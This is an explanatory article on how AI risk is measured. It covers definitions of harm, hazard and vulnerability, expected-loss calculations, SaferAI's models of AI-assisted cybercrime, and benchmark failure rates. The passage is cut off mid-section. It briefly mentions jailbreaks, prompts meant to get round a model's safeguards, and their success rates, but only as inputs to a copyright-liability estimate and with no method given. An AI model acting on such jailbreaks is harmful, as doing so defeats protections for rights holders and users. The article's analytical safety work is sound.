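# How AI risk measurement turns harm and vulnerability into things that can be observed

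## What has to be decided before a risk can be measured

AI risk measurement assigns numbers, or at least ranked levels, to the harm that an AI system might do. Developers measure risk before they release a model, regulators ask for the results, and academic researchers design many of the tests. Much of the method comes from older fields such as nuclear engineering and product safety. The tool most typical of AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

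Harm cannot be measured directly. It is a loss or wrong that a person, group, institution or environment suffers, and calling an event a harm is a judgement. Before measuring a risk, someone therefore has to decide what counts as harm and who or what counts as vulnerable, then choose observable quantities to represent both. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and their different approaches produce different figures.

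### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot answers 1,000,000 medical questions a month, each from a different person, and 1% of the answers are dangerously wrong. That makes 10,000 dangerous answers. Of the people who get one, 20% act on it, which leaves 2,000. For 5% of those 2,000 the error leads to a hospital stay:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 100 hospital stays a month

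If the users were older and sicker, so that the last share was 15% instead of 5%, the result would be 300 stays. A test of the chatbot's answers would give 1% in both cases, because the chatbot has not changed.

The dangerous answer is the *hazard*, a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. The 1% is the chatbot's *failure rate*, the share of cases in which it behaves in a way that the test counts as unsafe. *Exposure* is how many people or assets the hazard reaches, and how often: here 10,000 people a month. *Vulnerability* covers whatever makes an exposed person, group or system more likely to come to harm, or to worse harm. In the example it is the users' vulnerability, and it sits in the last two shares. (One could argue that the 20% belongs under exposure, since advice that nobody follows has hardly reached anyone. The total comes out the same.)

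The *consequence* is what happens when the hazard takes effect, described in plain terms, such as a person spending four nights in hospital. *Severity* is how bad that consequence is on a stated scale. The example has no severity scale yet and counts every hospital stay as one.

A hospital stay is also a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for something nobody can observe directly, in this case damage to health. It is convenient because hospitals keep records, but it misses people who stop taking a medicine and feel ill at home for a month, as well as those who die before the ambulance comes.

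| Step | What someone can observe | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 questions | Entries in the chatbot's logs | Which questions are medical |
| 1% dangerously wrong | Errors in a sample of answers | How bad the likely result must be before an error is "dangerous" |
| 20% act on the answer | Replies to a follow-up survey | Whether putting off a visit to the doctor is "acting" |
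| 5% go to hospital | Hospital records and an estimate of the cause | That hospital stays are the harm to count |
| 100 stays a month | Nothing new; this is arithmetic | Whether one night and thirty nights weigh the same, and how many stays are too many |

The choice of harm in the fourth row affects the total most. If a month of avoidable illness at home also counts as harm, then some of the other 1,900 people who acted on a dangerous answer would be counted too, and the total could grow up to twentyfold with no new information about the chatbot.

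Analysts of real systems rarely have all the figures. A company can count questions and grade answers, but to learn the later shares it would have to track what people do after they get an answer. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence quoted in Computer Weekly, data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks.

### What the official definitions leave open

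Most official definitions of risk combine a likelihood with a consequence, but they differ on what may count as a consequence and who has to suffer it.

Many product standards are based on ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability includes exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, so it would cover all three percentages in the invented example. The definition has no separate term for users' vulnerability, although the guide defines a "vulnerable consumer" as one at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information.

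Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition suits a power drill better than a chatbot. Suppose the medical chatbot gave worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect, and none of them happened to fall ill. Many would say the company had wronged them, but under this definition no harm would have occurred.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, uses the same formula for risk almost word for word. The 68 definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* include neither harm nor severity. The Act must mean harm in a broader sense than Guide 51 does, because its definition of "serious incident" covers infringements of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and the disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike a death,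 which a coroner can record as an event, an infringement is a legal finding, and the definition of risk includes no way to judge how severe it is.

People who apply the Act therefore have to supply their own definition of harm. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue that covers general-purpose AI. They kept the Act's definition of risk and defined harm as a negative event or social development that entails "value damage or loss" to people, property and the environment. They think this is broad enough for all the society-wide risks that the Act covers. It probably is, but such a broad definition still requires someone to define value damage.

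*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a wider list of who or what can be harmed. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, and those consequences may fall on individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. NIST adds that people who don't use the system may also be harmed. Consequences can also be good. An analyst of the chatbot could compare the benefit of 990,000 answers without a dangerous error with the harm of the 100 hospital stays, but the framework has no rule for weighing one against the other, and it leaves the tolerable level of risk to organisations, lawmakers and custom.

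ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), moves furthest from harm. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be positive or negative. The standard is for risks that organisations face, so what counts as a risk depends on the organisation's objectives. To the company behind the chatbot, 100 hospital stays are a risk only to the extent that they bring lawsuits, lost customers or a bad conscience. If nobody ever traces the stays to the chatbot, the company's risk may be close to nil while the patients' risk is unchanged. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set the standard aside in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* because advanced AI endangers society at large as well as its developer. An organisation can make public safety one of its objectives, but the protection of the public then depends on that organisation's choice. ISO list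 the standard as due for revision, and NIST are revising their framework too.

The definition with the most structure is also the oldest of these. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote with nuclear power in mind and argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer to the three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

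R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

For the invented chatbot, the part of the list that begins with a dangerous answer would look like this.

| Scenario | Probability per question | Cases a month | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user acts on the answer and goes to hospital | 0.0001 | 100 | A hospital stay |
| The user acts on it and stays out of hospital | 0.0019 | 1,900 | Illness at home, a missed treatment, or nothing |
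| The user ignores it | 0.0080 | 8,000 | Some worry, or nothing |

The set keeps probabilities and consequences separate, whereas a single figure would merge them. It can also cover several types of damage at once, since *x* can be a list (lives lost, property lost) or a single number. Analysts disagree about whether to then multiply the probabilities by the consequences, and Kaplan and Garrick opposed treating the product as the risk itself.

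They also distinguished hazard from risk, a distinction that much later writing on AI has blurred. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In terms of the set, a hazard is the list of scenarios and consequences without the probabilities.

One objection is that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding an entry for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. We always have some evidence about that probability, because any such scenario that had already happened would be on the list by name. For reactors, the evidence came from years of operation at many similar plants. AI systems have a much shorter record, and developers replace them quickly, so the lack of such events so far is much weaker evidence that the probability is low.

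Kaplan and Garrick call the *x* in the triplet a measure of damage and show how to use it once an analyst has one. Their formalism does not cover where this measure comes from or who agrees that what it measures is damage.

### Translation first, probability second

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) critiques current AI tests based on a review of 210 benchmarks. It starts with how older safety fields measure risk, which it describes in two steps. Engineers first translate values into things they can observe, so that "harm" and "vulnerability" become particular hazards, weaknesses, and consequences of some magnitude. They then use probability to handle uncertainty about whether and how often those consequences will occur. In functional safety, the field concerned with electronic equipment that people rely on for protection, an acceptable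 level of risk is expressed as a target probability of dangerous failure.

Social scientists call this translation *operationalisation*, which means turning a defined concept into a procedure that produces observations or scores, and some divide it into further levels. In AI testing it tends to happen twice. Researchers first use a set of prompts to represent the concept, then use a score on the model's outputs to represent what happened in response. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a proxy. A score for "dangerous medical advice" might be the share of 500 test questions on which a second AI model flagged the answer.

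Estimating a probability more precisely does not correct a bad choice of what to measure. The chatbot's makers could follow 50,000 users for a year and estimate the 5% to within a fraction of a percentage point. But if hospital stays are a poor proxy for damage to health, the estimate would still misrepresent that damage, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error.

The second step can also go wrong, when evaluators mistake a frequency for a probability. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A 1% failure rate on a test set is a frequency, and it is only part of the evidence for the probability that next month's users, who will ask their own questions, will get a dangerous answer.

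Yu and colleagues tried both steps on a small benchmark of their own, a real counterpart to the invented chatbot. They gave the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. Another language model graded the answers on a scale that clinicians use to rate therapists' competence, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. The researchers then combined the grades with an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, and with estimates of how often they ask, which chatbots they use, and how common and severe each problem is.

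On suicide attempts that result in injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 had the same failure rate, with 12.5% of each model's answers rated below "Good". But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol. This burden is exposure multiplied by the average shortfall of an answer, weighted by severity. Most of the difference comes from exposure, since the calculation assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. Exposure alone would make the burden about 20 times as large, so the lower ratio implies that gpt-5.6-sol's answers had a somewhat smaller average shortfall. How the models compare therefore depends on whether one measures failure rate, burden or average shortfall. Yu and colleagues note that the burden is neither a probability of harm nor a count of teenagers harmed.

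To measure severity, they started with a clinical instrument that sorts cases into four levels of urgency, from 0 to 3. This is an *ordinal scale*, which ranks the levels but does not measure how far apart they are. They needed those distances to multiply by severity, so they asked experts, and the levels became 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The 0.4 reflects a judgement that a level-2 case matters four times as much as a level-1 case. Observing teenagers could not have produced that number, and another panel might have chosen a different one.

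After the probabilities are estimated, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which again depends on values. ISO/IEC tie the tolerable level to "the current values of society" in a given context, which suggests a threshold that an analyst could find out. Kaplan and Garrick thought the question was badly put. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a sensible person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it and only if no other option gives the same benefits with less risk. On their view, 100 hospital stays a month would be unacceptable if a slower chatbot that involved a nurse did the same good at the same cost with 60, regardless of what society was used to tolerating. Gipiškis and colleagues ask who should decide, and hold that the moral part of the judgement should not be left to a company's safety engineers or managers alone.

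### How risk, hazard and harm get mixed up

Writers on AI often use the three words as if they were one. Pownall and Kanayama (2025) collect examples in *Risks vs. Harms*, drawn from their work for AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. They report that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe can exist for years without anyone getting hurt, so in the vocabulary of the chatbot example it is a hazard. They also report the reverse, that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 described AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

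Pownall and Kanayama suspect that companies prefer to talk about risks because harms raise questions of accountability, but they offer no evidence about motives. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as those that have already occurred. These definitions distinguish the two only by time and leave out probability, although a possible hospital stay next month is a risk precisely because it might not happen.

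A related problem is that catalogues of AI risk use different names for the same thing. Gipiškis and colleagues list "risk sources", such as flaws in training data. They note that the AI Risk Repository, a large public collection, lists these as "risks", and that some international standards would call them hazards. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. It is useful as a checklist, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, because an entry can be added without any likelihood or severity attached.

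The mix-up with the largest practical effect is between what an AI model can do and the risk it poses. According to Touzet and colleagues, public attempts to estimate AI risk are largely limited to measuring model capabilities. A capability is a source of risk and at best a proxy for hazard, so a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. Publishing the score as the estimate is like publishing the chatbot's 1% without considering who asks the questions, who acts on the answers and who ends up in hospital.

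### Five views and three disputes

Work on AI risk draws on five competing views of how to turn harm and vulnerability into things that can be observed, and each would treat the 100 hospital stays differently. In the first, risk is expected loss, so the analyst puts a value on each stay and adds up the values. Disaster researchers separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and would ask which of them explains the increase from 100 to 300. Systems engineers treat the chatbot, company, user and clinic as one system and look for the unsafe state in which a wrong answer goes uncorrected. Researchers trained in social-science measurement start by asking what "dangerously wrong" means and what evidence shows that the graders' labels capture that meaning. In the fifth view, harm is a comparison with a *baseline*, the situation without the chatbot or with some stated alternative, so the analyst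 asks how many of the 100 patients would have gone to hospital anyway.

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a hospital stay, a breach of rights and a loss of public trust can be placed on a single scale of severity. The second is whose vulnerability the analyst measures, since the word can refer to a patient, a social group, an institution or the AI system itself. The third, an empirical question, is whether the quantities researchers now measure, especially failure rates, predict harm to anyone.

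## Risk as expected loss

In the first of the five views, risk is expected loss. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the loss it would cause, and adds up the results:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N

The list is the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but the sum combines the probabilities and consequences they wanted to keep separate. *L* is the *loss function*, a rule that assigns an amount of harm, usually in money, to every outcome.

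For the invented chatbot, suppose that a hospital stay counts as a loss of $15,000, and that the 1,900 people who acted on a dangerous answer but stayed out of hospital lost $500 each on average. (Both amounts are invented too.) Then:

100 × $15,000 + 1,900 × $500 = $2,450,000 a month

The expected loss helps the company decide whether a safety change is worth its cost. A change that halved the share of dangerous answers would save about $1.2 million a month, so it would be worth paying $300,000 a month for, but not $3 million. The company couldn't work this out from the chatbot's 1% failure rate alone.

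### The case for a single figure

Such figures come from *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts estimate how likely each harmful chain of events is and how bad the outcome would be. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). At a nuclear plant, engineers estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, so they can see where an extra safeguard would help most.

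The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. This rule caps the probability of one very severe outcome rather than summing expected losses across outcomes, but it still combines probability and severity, and an engineer can check a design against it.

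AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the company applies corresponding safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants to replace these thresholds with estimates of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a threshold leaves out who would use the ability, against whom, and what else has to happen before anyone is hurt. It also doesn't measure how much risk the safeguards remove, so nobody can tell whether they are enough.

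Expected loss deals with these problems in principle, because attackers, victims and safeguards each change a term in the calculation. A regulator could set a limit in terms of harm and compare it with limits in other industries.

Perhaps the best argument for the method is that it makes mistakes easier to find. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can hardly be proved wrong, but if someone predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage figures don't move, they know to look for an error. Two experts who disagree about the total can also work out which term they disagree about.

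### SaferAI's cyber models

The most detailed attempt so far to do this for AI concerns cybercrime and espionage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models on one formula:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The combinations were chosen because they were realistic, had often occurred in the past, and seemed likely to become noticeably easier or more frequent with AI.

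For each scenario they then estimated a baseline, the loss in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. One scenario is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, used against small and medium-sized firms. They assumed ten criminal groups of about ten people each:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That makes 128 successful attacks. The 0.064 is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. The model assumes that the attacker must complete every step, so the product can be small even when each step has an 80% or 90% chance of success.

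The researchers estimate the damage per attack by adding recovery costs of $650,000 to an expected ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The published data conflict, and one survey they consulted implies that at least 56% of victims pay, which would raise the total damage by 18%. As a check, they calculated that their figures imply about $210,000 in ransom a year per gang member, before costs. Across the whole trade, that comes to roughly $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024.

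To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from schemes that reward people for reporting them. They showed experts a task from one of the benchmarks and asked them to imagine that attackers had an AI able to solve that task and every easier one. The experts then estimated how many attackers there would be, or the chance of an attacker completing a given step. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again.

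Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, and give reasons for them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. To cover all nine, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

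A *Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the estimates by repeated random draws. The program picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It did this 100,000 times for the simulated experts. The result is a spread of possible annual losses, whose average is the expected loss.

### What the cyber models produced

With AI as capable as the best public models of late 2025, the estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

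| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Up, by the largest factor |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Theft and resale of login details | Up |
| Criminal group of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Up |
| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware against small firms | Up |
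| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Down |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Up |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor | Down |

The rise in seven of the nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The falls in the other two are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought current AI tools would sometimes get in the attackers' way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average, so some of the fall comes from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

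The researchers could compare real and simulated experts only on ransomware against small firms. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied together, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total loss, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. If the human experts are right, the seven increases are probably too small, but there are no data on actual outcomes to check this against.

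The nine experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate only a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of difficulty. Some of their reasoning was more informative than their numbers. When discussing the number of attackers, several argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade isn't technical, since newcomers need a gang to accept them, and one gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Neither benchmark measures that barrier. Murray and colleagues admit that the benchmarks also have little to do with the size of a ransom, but they tied ransoms to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles.

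The step from a benchmark score to a level of ability was also rough. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 makes 120, so the researchers treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. It had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

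The best 2025 scores the researchers used were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by o3. Models have become much better at this kind of work since then. The researchers also estimated expected losses for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, and those losses are even higher. For Cybench at least, this case is probably closer to what models can do now. But the researchers chose the two benchmarks partly because models had not yet mastered them, and once models do, the scores can no longer show improvement.

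The estimates are higher because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but suggest that the results may still help to rank risks. Even that seems too optimistic, because the direction of two of the nine results may be an artefact. The exercise has been more useful for identifying the terms whose values nobody knows.

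### Weighting failures by how common requests are

The nine cyber models depend on expert judgement throughout. Yu and colleagues tried something simpler, which uses counts of real requests. A benchmark might contain as many prompts about self-harm as about sex, whereas users ask about one far more often than the other. They therefore multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that belong to the category:

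weighted failure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark built around regulations and company policies, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, are as follows.

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
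|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(These figures come from the appendix. The table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories.)

The model performs only slightly worse on sexual content than on violence in the benchmark, but after weighting, failures on sexual content are almost ten times as common as failures on violence.

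Weighting can change how models rank on total failures across categories, although Yu and colleagues hold that it leaves the ranking unchanged. Within one category the ranking does stay the same, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. Averaged over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and the smaller Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) refused 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. After weighting, Opus has about 20,000 failures per million requests and Llama about 13,700, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests that dominate real use.

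That doesn't necessarily make Llama safer. WildChat's users may not be typical, as the researchers note, and real requests may be milder than benchmark prompts with the same label. More importantly, the weighted rate counts every failure as equally bad. For Claude 3 Haiku, a failure on self-harm would have to be about a thousand times as harmful as a failure on sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to expected loss. People would disagree about whether that ratio is reasonable, and request counts can't resolve the disagreement.

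### From a failure rate to a copyright bill

In another calculation, Yu and colleagues add the missing loss term, in dollars. They estimate what a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo might pay each year because the model reproduces copyrighted material in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get round its safeguards. They wanted only an order of magnitude, so they rounded each factor to a whole or half power of ten.

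| Factor | Estimate | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year (1,000 daily users, 10 requests each) | 3.65 million | 10^6.5 |
| Share of requests that are jailbreaks | 1% | 10^−2 |
| Share of copyright jailbreaks that succeed | 0.6% | 10^−2 |
| Share of infringements that end in a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 10^−3 |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | 10^4.5 |
| **Expected liability a year** | **about $13,800** | **$10,000** |

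Without rounding, the model fails about 219 times a year, and on average fewer than one of those failures leads to a claim. The expected loss is $13,800, close enough to $10,000 for an estimate of this kind.

The last factor, $31,591, has a larger problem. It was calculated from 202 awards in US copyright cases by averaging the logarithms of the awards and converting the result back to dollars. This gives a typical award, but expected loss requires the ordinary average, which can be much higher. If one court awards $1,000 and another awards $1 million, the first method gives about $31,600, while the company has paid an average of $500,500 per case.

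The size of the gap depends on how widely the awards vary. Yu and colleagues report that an award two standard deviations above the middle, on the logarithmic scale, is about $2.9 million. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.98 powers of ten, or σ ≈ 2.26 in natural logarithms. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, then:

average award = $31,591 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $31,591 × 13 ≈ $400,000

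The expected liability would then be roughly thirteen times higher, or about $180,000 a year. This estimate assumes that awards follow a lognormal curve, which real awards may not, and anyone with the data could avoid the assumption by averaging the 202 awards directly. The researchers wanted to show a typical case without rare, enormous awards, but an expected loss includes them, and here they would account for most of it.

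Two of the other factors are also weak. The researchers had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share for jailbreaks of every kind, which they acknowledge is probably too high. The 0.2% is the number of copyright lawsuits in a year divided by the number of takedown notices. A passage that a chatbot reproduces in a private conversation may never lead to a notice, so the true share could be much lower. Correcting these two factors would lower the estimate, but correcting the average would raise it, so the net effect is unknown.

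Even a correct average leaves out how much outcomes vary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hiring tools. Under a common US rule, a tool is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The paper compares two situations that both look acceptable because the average ratio is 85%. In the one with more variation, the chance of falling below 80% is over 60% greater. An analyst can account for this variation by reporting the probability that losses exceed some amount, which Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers may prefer to an expected loss.

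### Probabilities for events that have never happened

The usual objection to expected loss is that the probabilities of the worst outcomes are guesses. Nobody has a record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as airlines do for accidents using records of many millions of flights.

Rare failures are also harder to assess in AI because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Engineers can use the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers to estimate how often a power grid will fail, even if that grid has never failed. Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour probabilistic assessment, compare applying it to AI with modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. Yu and colleagues report an argument by Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety, that the method may be wrong for AI because it suits components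 that break at random, whereas AI failures emerge from interactions among people, organisations and software.

They reply that this applies equally to nuclear power and aviation, where safety also depends on people and organisations. Engineers in those fields know their estimates are incomplete. They use these estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

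Wisakanto and colleagues would also replace precise probabilities with broad bands. An assessor without data can place a scenario between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, for example, and write down the assumptions behind the choice. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar practice in risk science, where a probability can be treated as a degree of belief, as it is by Kaplan and Garrick. A 25% to 50% chance that an AI gives false information means that the assessor thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in a single toss. The assessor should add whether the knowledge behind the estimate is strong, moderate or weak.

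These replies make the estimates more honest but can also make them less useful. Suppose an event would cost $1 trillion and experts put its yearly probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $1 billion a year. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would learn only that the experts don't know whether the risk exceeds it. That is still worth knowing, and a company that relies on a capability threshold faces the same uncertainty without having written it down.

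The argument that data can expose a model's mistakes is also much weaker for rare catastrophes. A year or two of data can count heavily against a prediction that ransomware losses will double, but a decade without a catastrophe is almost no evidence for or against an estimate that its yearly probability is one in ten thousand.

SaferAI's cyber models do not extend to unprecedented attacks. An attack that nobody carries out today has a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. They also recognise that controlled trials, with and without AI, would be better evidence than expert judgement where they are possible, but nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers. Expected loss is therefore a good measure where losses are frequent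 and recorded, as with fraud or ransomware. For unprecedented events, it is mainly a way of setting out assumptions, and the total deserves little weight.

### Who writes the loss function

The other objection is that someone has to supply the loss function, as with Kaplan and Garrick's measure of damage, and most of the value judgement is made in choosing that function. This objection would hold even if every probability were exact.

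*CENTRY*, a framework by Banerjee and Raju (2026), shows how far a method can develop without one. They define AI risk as expected loss, with *L* covering the type and severity of harm, the number of people and systems affected, and how fast the effects could spread. They don't specify how to combine these into one number. Their framework is meant to monitor an AI system in use, and from the system's behaviour it infers how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model:

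R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Each component has a risk budget, which is the maximum risk it may contribute. Banerjee and Raju prove, under stated assumptions, that the system can keep within its budgets. They also state that CENTRY does not directly observe the risk, the loss function or the probabilities of harmful outcomes, and that someone must specify or calibrate harm for each field before its ratings can be used in practice. Until then, the proofs concern quantities with no fixed connection to anyone's injury or loss, so a hospital could keep within its budget without knowing how many deaths the budget allowed.

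SaferAI's researchers count all harm in US dollars "for simplicity", while noting that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. The copyright calculation also uses dollars, but it measures what the company would pay. If an author never finds out about the copying, the loss is zero, even if the author would have objected.

Defenders of expected loss can answer that every method includes such judgements. A company that sets a capability threshold has decided how much danger it will tolerate, usually without giving a figure for the harm. With a loss function, the judgement is written down, so others can change it. In the chatbot example, someone who thinks $500 is far too little for a month of illness at home can enter $5,000 instead, which raises the monthly loss from $2.45 million to $11 million.

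This is a good answer when the analyst publishes the loss function and shows how changing it affects the result. It doesn't help when the function is missing, as in *CENTRY*, or when the analyst has chosen it by picking a convenient unit. It also assumes that people can express each harm as an amount, which is easier for a hospital bill than for a wrongful refusal of asylum.

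## Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

An earthquake that kills thousands of people in one city may kill almost nobody in another with stronger buildings. Disaster researchers explain such differences by dividing risk into three factors: hazard (the earthquake), exposure (the people and buildings it reaches) and vulnerability (how easily those people and buildings are harmed).

In the invented medical chatbot example, the hazard and exposure were the same for ordinary users as for older and sicker ones, so vulnerability accounts for the whole increase from 100 to 300 hospital stays a month. The company would learn from the expected loss alone that the problem had grown, but not that the chatbot had not become worse.

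### From floods to climate change

In 1979, experts who met under UNDRO, the UN's disaster relief office at the time, defined the factors so that an analyst could multiply them. Hazard was the probability of an event of a given strength in a given period. The "elements at risk", which later writers call exposure, were the people, buildings and activities in the area. Vulnerability was the share of them that the event would destroy, from 0 to 1. Take 1,000 houses worth $100,000 each, a flood with a yearly probability of 1%, and a vulnerability of 0.4:

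1,000 × $100,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = $400,000 a year

The result is an expected loss. In its original form, then, this view was a way of taking an expected loss apart.

Later UN definitions broadened vulnerability to cover physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. The UN's current terminology also adds a fourth factor, *capacity*, meaning the resources a community has for managing disasters. These include infrastructure and institutions but also social relationships and leadership, which are hard to express as a share between 0 and 1.

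The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) at first treated exposure as part of vulnerability. In its 2007 assessment, a system's vulnerability depended on the climate change it was exposed to, how sensitive it was, and how well it could adapt. The panel's 2012 report on extreme events separated exposure from vulnerability. A family on a floodplain is exposed, but if it can afford to raise its house above the water, it may not be very vulnerable. The distinction matters in practice because policies can reduce exposure by moving people off the floodplain or reduce vulnerability by paying to raise their houses.

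The IPCC's most recent assessment, from 2021 and 2022, also counts human responses to climate change as a source of risk, since they can fail or cause damage. A sea wall that protects a town may also encourage people to build behind it.

### How AI researchers took up the equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommended the three factors to people who work on AI safety:

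Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

In the equation, "hazard" means how severe and how common a hazard is. One of their examples is a chemical plant, whose owners can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). They call the equation "notional" and write that "×" only indicates interaction, so they don't intend anyone to calculate risk by multiplying three numbers. However, they add that one can combine several hazards into an expected risk by weighting each by its probability, which would require numbers.

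They also give a longer version, which divides by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it:

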